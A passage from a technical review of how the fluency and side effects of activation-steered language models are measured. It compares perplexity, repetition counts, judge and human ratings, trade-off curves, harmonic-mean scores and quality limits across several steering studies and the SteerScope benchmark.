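| Weak, measure A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Weak, measure B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
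| Medium, measure A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Medium, measure B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Strong, measure A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Strong, measure B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The averages match exactly, so the correlation between them is 1, but over the 12 individual texts the correlation is 0.25, as is Cohen's kappa. At medium strength, measure A gives its best score to the text that measure B scores worst. Researchers could use either measure to show that stronger steering does more damage, but a filter based on A would discard different texts from a filter based on B.

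Conversely, perplexity might order the texts within each method correctly but still rank the methods wrongly, if one method produces text in an unusual style that raises all its perplexity scores.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* provides a real example, though for target effect rather than fluency. Two judges, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, each made 7,200 comparisons between steered and unsteered answers, deciding which put more emphasis on a given value. They gave the same verdict, counting ties, in 59.2 per cent of cases (kappa 0.39). The paper then scores each of nine steering methods by how much more it increased emphasis on the target value than on other values. Both judges put the same method first, with scores of 15.25 and 15.42 percentage points.

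The close agreement that the paper reports at method level holds mainly for the winner. Across all nine methods, the two judges' published scores have a rank correlation of only about 0.5. One method came eighth with DeepSeek and second with GPT-4o. The other eight methods had similar scores, so small differences between the judges were enough to change their order. Averaging removes random errors but not a consistent difference in how two judges interpret the same answers.

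The wording of the question also affects the result. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to choose between two versions of the method on the same 50 items, it chose one version on 20, 24 or 33 of them, depending on the phrasing.

The human study in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* showed a similar gap. People and the judge ranked the methods in the same order but agreed poorly on the fluency of individual texts.

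Averages can also depend heavily on one model. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports perplexity alongside scores from a classifier trained to sort text into low, medium and high quality. On one dataset, steering raised average perplexity, mainly because of a spike in Ministral-3-8B. On another, the average quality score was 3.82 per cent higher for the steered models than for the unsteered ones.

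### When perplexity and repetition rise together

Eshraghi and colleagues found that perplexity and repetition agreed. Their method adds the steering vector at randomly chosen tokens. When they steered Gemma-2 2B away from toxic language, steering a larger share of tokens raised both GPT-2 perplexity and the share of repeated 3-grams and 4-grams. When they steered every token and increased the strength, perplexity was stable at first and then rose sharply, and repetition also jumped.

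This seems to contradict the low perplexity of loops, but it depends on how much of the text is repeated. If a share s of the tokens is in repeated phrases with a loss of r nats each, and the other tokens have a loss of u, then

average loss = s · r + (1 − s) · u

With r at 0.1, some plausible values give:

| Text | Share repeated (s) | Loss elsewhere (u) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0 | 3 | 20 |
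| Clumsy, with some repeated phrases | 0.2 | 5 | 56 |
| Mostly a loop | 0.9 | 5 | 1.8 |

Perplexity and repetition rise together while most of the text is new but increasingly odd. Once the text is mostly a loop, repetition keeps rising but perplexity falls. Averaged over many outputs, both measures can also rise if some outputs loop and others turn into unrelated words.

The printed examples fit the middle row of the table. A text that Eshraghi and colleagues steered towards fear contains the phrase "But I don still coming back into the forest", which is ungrammatical but not a loop. Their repetition penalty may have caused this error, because the text had already used "can't" and the penalty therefore made another "'t" less likely after "don".

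The penalty was one of three safeguards. The others restored the activation's original length and limited how far it could move along the steering direction. In one test, perplexity was about 82 without the safeguards and 30 with them, and repetition fell to about a third. The fall in repetition is weak evidence of better writing, because the penalty suppresses repeated tokens directly. The fall in perplexity is stronger evidence, because suppressing loops alone would tend to raise perplexity. Eshraghi and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the study doesn't show how closely either statistic matched readers' judgments of fluency.

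Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found that the relationship between perplexity and rated coherence varied between models. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including an evil one and a humorous one, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate coherence from 0 to 100. In both models, coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when steering strengthened the persona than when steering suppressed it. Qwen's perplexity rose by similar amounts in both directions, so it did not reflect this difference. Llama's perplexity rose markedly when steering strengthened the persona, roughly in line with the loss of coherence.

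If Qwen's damaged text contained more loops and Llama's more broken sentences, that would explain the results. Counting each kind of damage would test this. The coherence score also covers clarity and hallucination, which perplexity hardly measures. One of the six personas was a tendency to invent facts, so successful steering towards it would lower the coherence score even if the sentences were perfect. Multiple-choice tests were even less informative. For the other five personas, accuracy on a general-knowledge test changed by no more than 0.5 per cent, even at strengths where the writing was incoherent.

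### Two value-steering systems

*VISPA* reports a small rise in perplexity, from 13.98 to 16.05. It also reports the rates of repetition and gibberish for three steering methods. The default adds just enough of the steering vector for a small classifier to detect the value. The projection version uses the main direction in which activations differ between texts for and against the value, and the averaging version uses a difference of means.

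| Version | Average length | Repetition | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 131.1 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Projection | 103.6 | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Averaging | 43.1 | 15.3% | 11.9% |

The default appears to produce the least gibberish but the most repetition, so the choice between it and the projection version depends on which fault matters more. Perplexity would be a poor way to decide, because gibberish raises it and repetition lowers it. The default's repetition may also have kept *VISPA*'s perplexity close to the baseline. *VISPA* does not report the unsteered model's repetition rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the 17.3 per cent repetition rate is due to steering.

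When the paper groups the results by value instead of by version, the gibberish and repetition rates rise together. The texts for truthfulness, universalism and fairness had the most gibberish and repetition and were the shortest. Two measures can therefore appear to agree or disagree depending on how researchers group the outputs.

Differences in answer length also complicate the comparison. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* addresses this by averaging the loss over only the first 50 tokens of each answer.

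In the spillover study, perplexity and a judge differed over the plain, or naive, version of the method and the version corrected for overlapping values. GPT-4o rated the fluency of 50 answers from each version and from the unsteered model:

| Measure | Unsteered | Naive | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean perplexity | 2.27 | 2.48 | 2.60 |
| Mean fluency (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The unsteered model scores highest on both measures. The two steered versions differ by 0.02 in fluency, which over 50 answers amounts to one extra point on one answer. The unsteered model and the corrected version differ by eight points in total, which is still small.

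The correction may have raised perplexity by making the answers more specific. In one example, a user asks how to get a landlord to install better insulation, and the researchers steer the model towards accuracy. The naive answer argues from cost savings. The corrected answer recommends taking photographs and measuring the R-value, a rating of how well insulation works. Such technical details are usually harder to predict than familiar arguments about cost, so the higher perplexity could mean that the steering worked. One example can't show that this explains the average difference.

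### Which measure catches which damage

The table below assumes that researchers treat lower perplexity as better, count word variety within each text, and show raters and judges only the text. "Reverses" means the damage improves the score. Cells marked "tested" are based on experiments, and the others on reasoning about how each measure works.

| Damage | Perplexity | Word variety | Human fluency rating | Judge's fluency rating |
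|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loops | reverses (tested) | detects (tested) | detects (tested) | detects (tested) |
| Redundant phrases | misses | misses | often misses (tested) | often misses (tested) |
| Strings of unrelated words | detects (tested) | reverses | detects | detects |
| Scrambled word order | detects | misses | detects | detects (tested) |
| Fluent answer to another question | misses | misses | misses | misses |
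| Contradictions in fluent text | misses | misses | often misses | often misses |
| The same answer to every request | reverses | misses | misses | misses |

The evidence is strongest for loops. Experiments with copied text show that loops lower perplexity, and several steering studies show that word counts and judges detect them. The cell for human ratings is based mainly on those collected by Macocco and colleagues, which usually matched the judge's ratings in a sample where repetition was common.

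The tested cells for redundant phrases and word order come from Hu and colleagues, who damaged ordinary text and used GPT-3.5 as the judge. A current model may judge better. For unrelated words, the perplexity result comes from random-word generators and from Ahmed's headline-style experiment, which changed token scores instead of activations.

Other measures can cover some of the gaps in the last three rows. A separate relevance rating can detect answers to the wrong question, and the average similarity between outputs can detect uniformity. Contradictions and invented facts require a check against the source or a close reading of the whole text. These faults may need the most attention at moderate steering strengths, since Braun and colleagues saw invented facts before loops. They saw invented facts more often when steering towards sentiment than towards readability.

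## How the choice of measure changes trade-off curves

Steering methods use different strength scales, so comparing two methods at the same strength is not very informative. Researchers compare trade-off curves, which plot quality against target effect as the strength rises. The same outputs can give very different curves depending on the quality measure, because repetitive loops and unrelated words move perplexity, word counts and ratings in different directions.

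### Building and reading a curve

To build a trade-off curve, researchers generate answers to the same prompts at several steering strengths, including zero. They score every answer for target effect and quality, then average each score at each strength. They plot one point per strength, with average target effect on the horizontal axis and average quality on the vertical axis, and join the points in order of strength.

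At a given target effect, the method with the higher curve is better. Curves often cross, so the better method depends on how much target effect the user needs. Prompting has no strength setting, so it appears as a single point. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one.

The lines between measured points on a trade-off curve are guesses. In the experiment by Diallo and colleagues, a line drawn for disgust between strengths 0.20 and 0.35 would have put comprehensibility at 4.24 for a strength of 0.25, but people rated it 4.66.

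At very high steering strengths, the text may no longer express anything recognisable. The target effect then falls along with quality, and the curve turns back to the left. The main plots in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* end each curve at its highest target effect. Nobody would choose a strength beyond that point, but the plots don't show how close that point is to a collapse.

Curves can also improve before they get worse. In the same study, some weak interventions raised a small model's score on a general-knowledge test above the unsteered score. When the researchers reversed the steering direction, these gains disappeared or became losses, so a small disturbance to the activations doesn't help in general. The gains probably came from overlap between the steered concept and the knowledge tested.

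### Same outputs, different winners

In this invented example, method A starts repeating itself as steering strength rises, and method B produces unrelated words at its highest strength. The unsteered model has a perplexity of 12 and a type-token ratio of 0.68.

| Method and strength | Target effect (0 to 2) | Perplexity | Type-token ratio | Judged fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 | 0.8 | 13 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
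| A, 2 | 1.4 | 11 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| A, 3 | 1.8 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| B, 1 | 0.7 | 15 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| B, 2 | 1.3 | 22 | 0.71 | 1.6 |
| B, 3 | 1.6 | 60 | 0.78 | 0.6 |

A common way to choose an operating point is to set a quality limit and take the strength with the highest target effect that meets it. Three reasonable limits give three different results:

| Limit | Best strength for A | Best strength for B | Winner |
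|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of 18 or less | 3 (target effect 1.8) | 1 (0.7) | A at 3 |
| Type-token ratio of 0.61 or more | 1 (0.8) | 3 (1.6) | B at 3 |
| Judged fluency of 1.5 or more | 1 (0.8) | 2 (1.3) | B at 2 |

The perplexity limit selects text that is almost entirely repetitive loops, even though it is only one and a half times the baseline. The type-token ratio limit, about 90 per cent of the baseline, selects the same method as the judge, but at a steering strength where the text has broken down.

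Applying both automatic limits removes the broken text but also rejects B at strength 2, whose perplexity is 22, so A wins at strength 1, by 0.8 to 0.7. With a perplexity limit of 24 instead of 18, B at strength 2 passes and the combined rule agrees with the judge. The exact limit can therefore decide the winner even when the combination of measures is sensible.

The full curves for judged fluency contain more information than any of these rules. At a target effect of 1.3, B has a fluency of 1.6 and the line for A passes through about 1.2. The lines cross at a target effect of about 1.55, and A scores higher beyond that point. But both methods have a fluency of 0.75 or less by then, so A's advantage has no practical value.

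In this example, the judge leads to the most sensible choice only because its scores are accurate. A judge that shares a bias with the steered model could distort the curve in other ways.

Damaged text can also raise the score for target effect, which is on the horizontal axis. A loop such as "carrot carrot carrot" can score high because it keeps repeating the concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* instructs its judge to ignore grammar, logical coherence and fluency when rating the concept. This keeps the ratings separate, but it also lets a loop get full marks for the concept. If perplexity is the quality measure, the loop improves the curve on both axes.

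### Dividing the effect by perplexity

A curve is hard to put in a results table, so researchers often reduce it to one number. von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, proposed an early version called the perplexity-normalized effect size. They steered Llama 2 and Mistral models towards and away from concepts such as humour, creativity and truthfulness. At each strength α, they calculated

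( p(α) − p(0) ) / ( PPL(α) / PPL(0) )

where p is the probability that an answer shows the concept and PPL is perplexity. If steering raises p by 0.6 and doubles the perplexity, the result is 0.3. The effect size is the highest value of this ratio minus the lowest, over strengths in both directions.

Taking the highest and lowest measured values makes the result sensitive to noise. At extreme strengths the text turns into gibberish, and the classifier that detects the concept becomes unreliable. von Rütte and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to the measurements and took its highest and lowest points. They assumed that the effect levels off as strength rises and that the logarithm of perplexity grows with α². The second assumption treats steering towards and away from a concept as equally damaging, but in the persona experiments by Izawa and colleagues the damage differed by direction.

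The perplexity in the published score measures how well the steered model predicts 128 conversations that people rated as high quality. Loops in the model's own output therefore can't lower it, but as with any perplexity measured on fixed text, a model can also loop without raising it. A loop that names the concept could still raise the score through p, because the classifier is applied to the model's own answers.

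The formula would reward loops twice if it used the perplexity of the generated text instead. In the invented example, if the unsteered model never shows the target and target effect replaces p, Method A at strength 3 would score 1.8 / (5/12), or 4.3, and Method B at strength 2 would score 1.3 / (22/12), or 0.7. The worst text in the table would score about six times as high as the text selected under the judge's limit.

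von Rütte and colleagues also report how far they could steer while keeping perplexity below 10. Within that limit, they could move the probability of humour in one Llama model between 0.26 and 0.84. A fixed limit of this kind allows more damage in a model whose unsteered perplexity is low than in one that starts close to 10.

### When to take the harmonic mean

*AXBENCH* reduces each answer to one number by taking the harmonic mean of its concept, relevance and fluency scores:

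3 / ( 1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency )

The combined score is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. An ordinary mean would give 1.33 to a repetitive output that names the concept and scores 2, 2 and 0.

A method's overall score depends on whether researchers take the harmonic mean before or after averaging over answers. Suppose one answer scores 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and another scores 2 for concept and relevance but 0 for fluency. Their harmonic means are 2 and 0, which average to 1.0. Averaging each quality first gives 2, 2 and 1, and the harmonic mean of those is 1.5.

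Averaging first can never give a lower result, and it can hide a method that fails every time. In this invented case, neither answer is usable:

| Answer | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer without the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Loop about the concept | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of each column | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The average of the two harmonic means is 0, but the harmonic mean of the averages is 1.2. Steering often produces this mixture because the same strength can be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

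Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, state that they take the harmonic mean for each generated text and then average the results over the dataset. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* does the same. Readers can't calculate this figure from a paper that publishes only the three average scores.

Even when calculated in the right order, the harmonic mean can favour a steering strength that a fluency limit would reject. For example, an answer that scores 2 for relevance, 1 for concept and 2 for fluency has a harmonic mean of 1.5, and so does one that scores 2 for relevance, 2 for concept and 1 for fluency. Researchers who want to preserve fluency would prefer the first answer, so they need to see the separate scores.

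### How a quality limit picks the winner

Limits on judged quality avoid the problems with perplexity, but results still depend on where the limit is set. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses a limit of 85 out of 100 for both fluency and relevance in its main results for personality traits and emotions. An appendix tests how much this choice matters by repeating the whole selection with limits between 50 and 90.

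On the five personality traits, the winner changes at the strictest limit. These are percentage increases in target effect over the unsteered models, averaged over three models:

| Method | Limit 50 | Limit 70 | Limit 75 | Limit 85 | Limit 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's new method | 37 | 34 | 33 | 29 | 17 |
| Linear-AcT | 26 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| Principal components | 28 | 26 | 23 | 20 | 14 |

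Linear-AcT moves activations part or all of the way towards their values in text that shows the target. It steers fairly gently, and most of its outputs meet the strict limits, so its result hardly changes. The new method has a stronger effect at its best settings, but many of those settings no longer meet the limit when it rises from 85 to 90. The principal-components method steers along the main directions in which activations vary within text that shows the target. It ranks second at the looser limits and third at 75.

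The result at 90 doesn't clearly favour Linear-AcT, because its average on the Gemma model covers only four of the five traits. No strength met the limit for the remaining trait, whereas the new method met the limit on all five. Leaving out a difficult trait can raise an average considerably. For example, gains of 40, 30, 30, 20 and 5 per cent average 25, but the first four average 30.

On emotions, the new method leads at every limit, and its lead over the principal-components method grows from 48 to 75 percentage points as the limit rises from 75 to 90. A strict limit therefore doesn't always favour the gentlest method. Linear-AcT's effect on emotions was too weak for it to match the new method.

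The main *AXBENCH* results in the same study use no quality limit, but the appendix adds one on the scale from 0 to 2. To keep the comparison fair, each column includes only concepts for which every method has an acceptable strength:

| | No limit | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, increase over unsteered (%) | 404 | 368 | 184 | 91 | – |
| Linear-AcT (%) | 198 | 182 | 138 | 74 | – |
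| Principal components (%) | 193 | 180 | 119 | 87 | – |
| Concepts remaining | 50 | 50 | 32 | 11 | 0 |

The new method stays first, but at 1.6 it leads by only 4 percentage points, with 11 concepts left. According to the appendix, the other methods keep the same order throughout, but its figures show the principal-components method overtaking Linear-AcT at 1.6. Both differences are too small to mean much with so few concepts.

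Because these limits apply to averages, they can let broken answers through. If nine answers in ten score 95 for fluency and the tenth scores 0, the average of 85.5 still passes a limit of 85.

### Twenty-three methods on one benchmark

SteerScope, the October 2026 benchmark from *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measures trade-offs much more broadly, comparing 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2. Many of the steering methods ran at 14 strengths. At each strength, the researchers collected ten answers for each of 500 concepts, and a judge rated the answers with the *AXBENCH* fluency rubric.

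Fluency is one of 11 side effects in the benchmark. The others include relevance, mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and refusals of harmless requests. For each side effect, the researchers subtract the steered score from the unsteered score, reversing the sign where lower is better, and divide by the range of the scale. The composite side effect is the average of the 11 results. A value of 0.10 means an average loss of 10 per cent of the range.

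In both models, side effects generally grew as steering became more effective, as expected. No activation steering method had a stronger target effect than prompting without also having a larger composite side effect. One method, A-PSR, learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations. At its selected strength on the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points with a composite side effect of 0.12.

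Other measures put different methods first. The following results come from English prompts and 50 concepts on the larger model. All the columns show changes from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in target effect | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance | Gain in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tailored to the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
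| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

On a plot of fluency against target effect, the fixed prompt dominates the other three methods. It tells the model to include the concept even if the answer doesn't make sense, so the model writes good English that often doesn't address the question. A-PSR has the highest harmonic mean. The tailored prompt loses the least relevance, and no other method in the benchmark dominates it when all 11 side effects are included.

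A composite score depends on how much weight each side effect gets. The researchers tested this by drawing a million random sets of weights. When the weights were drawn evenly, no other method dominated the tailored prompt in 99.8 per cent of draws on the smaller model and 99.9 per cent on the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few side effects, the figures dropped to 89 and 92 per cent. Prompting is therefore less likely to be dominated for users who care about many side effects than for users who care about only one or two.

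The researchers also ranked the methods by each side effect separately and calculated rank correlations between these rankings. Agreement was mixed on the smaller model and generally stronger on the larger one. The researchers suggest that the smaller model already fails many of the harder test questions, so its scores have less room to fall under steering. The ranking by refusals of harmless requests had weak or negative correlations with most of the others.

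In the published scores for English prompts, fluency loss and relevance loss are only weakly correlated across the 23 methods, with rank correlations of about 0.2 on the smaller model and 0.3 on the larger one. Fully fine-tuned versions of the smaller model lost 0.68 points of relevance but only 0.10 of fluency, while principal-components steering lost 0.25 of relevance and 0.36 of fluency. Which of these two methods ranks higher therefore depends on whether a study measures relevance or fluency.

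Trade-offs also change with the language of the prompts. The researchers kept each method's strength fixed and tested it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, 9 of the 13 methods that worked reasonably well in English lost more fluency in these languages than in English, relative to the unsteered model in the same language. On the larger model, the published figures show the same for 10 of 15. Difference-of-means steering on the smaller model had almost exactly the same target effect as in English, but its fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A lower strength might have avoided some of this loss, but tests on English prompts alone would have given no reason to choose one.

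### Damage that builds up over a conversation

Most trade-off curves come from single answers, so they can miss problems that develop over a longer conversation. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts in 20-turn conversations, using six opening requests for each concept and a fixed series of follow-up questions. They kept the strength that worked best on the first answer, and difference-of-means steering fell into loops.

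The table shows the share of replies that scored at least 1 out of 2, averaged over the first three turns and the last three:

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| The study's new method | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Principal components | 9% → 4% | 100% → 100% | 9% → 4% |
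| Prompting | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

With difference-of-means steering, the share of replies that were both on concept and fluent fell from 36 to 10 per cent. The concept score alone would not show this drop, because replies that got stuck in loops kept mentioning the concept. Replies steered with the principal-components method stayed perfectly fluent throughout because the method had almost no effect.

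Readers can't calculate the last column from the other two. If 51 per cent of replies are on concept and 65 per cent are fluent, the share that are both could be anywhere from 16 to 51 per cent. Researchers have to check each reply for both, just as they have to take the harmonic mean for each answer.

Damage can build up over a conversation because each broken reply becomes part of the context for the next. A trade-off curve based on first replies can therefore understate the damage at a given steering strength. The test used only one strength, so it can't show whether replies would have taken longer to break down under weaker steering.

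Prompting, by contrast, stayed fluent but gradually lost the concept. The new method finished 9 percentage points ahead of prompting, but each figure comes from only 30 conversations, so chance could easily explain that gap. Chance is much less likely to explain the fall from 36 to 10 per cent.

### What readers need to check a curve

The unsteered score should appear on the same plot for every measure and every set of prompts. A meaningless steering vector is also a useful control. SteerScope includes one made by shuffling the labels on the training examples. At its best strength, this vector raised the larger model's harmonic mean by 0.03. Spherical steering, a real method, raised it by only 0.02, so there is no sign that it worked on these prompts.

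A study should plot separate trade-off curves for fluency and relevance, and report a repetition count alongside any perplexity score. When the curves disagree, the reason is often informative. In the invented example, A's perplexity and type-token ratio fall together, which points to loops. B's perplexity rises while its ratio stays high, which points to unrelated words.

Each point also needs an error range. SteerScope draws 5,000 random samples of concepts, with repeats allowed, recalculates the curve for each sample and marks the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of results. This range shows how much the curve depends on the choice of concepts, but it doesn't include randomness in the generated answers, the judge's ratings or the training of each method, so the true uncertainty is larger.

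Researchers should choose the steering strength on separate data from those used for the reported results, because the strength that scores best often does so partly by chance. Suppose 11 strengths are equally good and the average score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 11 scores will then be about 0.16 too high on average. Prompting has only one setting, so its score is not inflated in this way.

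Studies differ in whether they choose the steering strength and report scores on separate data. Wu and colleagues choose the strength on half of the instructions and report scores on the other half, which leaves only five instructions for each step. Jørgensen and Hansen generate 20 answers at every strength and repeat the split many times to reduce noise. In their multiple-choice tests, Hundia and colleagues use 50 examples to choose the layer and strength and another 50 to report accuracy. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* chooses some of its settings on separate data but not the strength, so its absolute scores are probably somewhat too high. SteerScope also uses the same answers to choose the strength and report scores in its main comparison, but it picks one strength per method from thousands of answers, so luck affects the results much less.

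Finally, readers need randomly chosen sample texts from each steering strength, including strengths that the researchers rejected. In one example from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, a user asks for a total profit percentage, and the model, steered towards accountability with Linear-AcT, replies with a polished paragraph about collective responsibility. Readers who see the reply can immediately tell why it scores 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance.

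Reading samples can also expose a faulty baseline. In von Rütte and colleagues' humour examples, the unsteered Llama model repeatedly inserts the German word "Unterscheidung", meaning "distinction", into its English answers. The stray word counts as normal in any score relative to that baseline, and only someone who reads the text would notice it.
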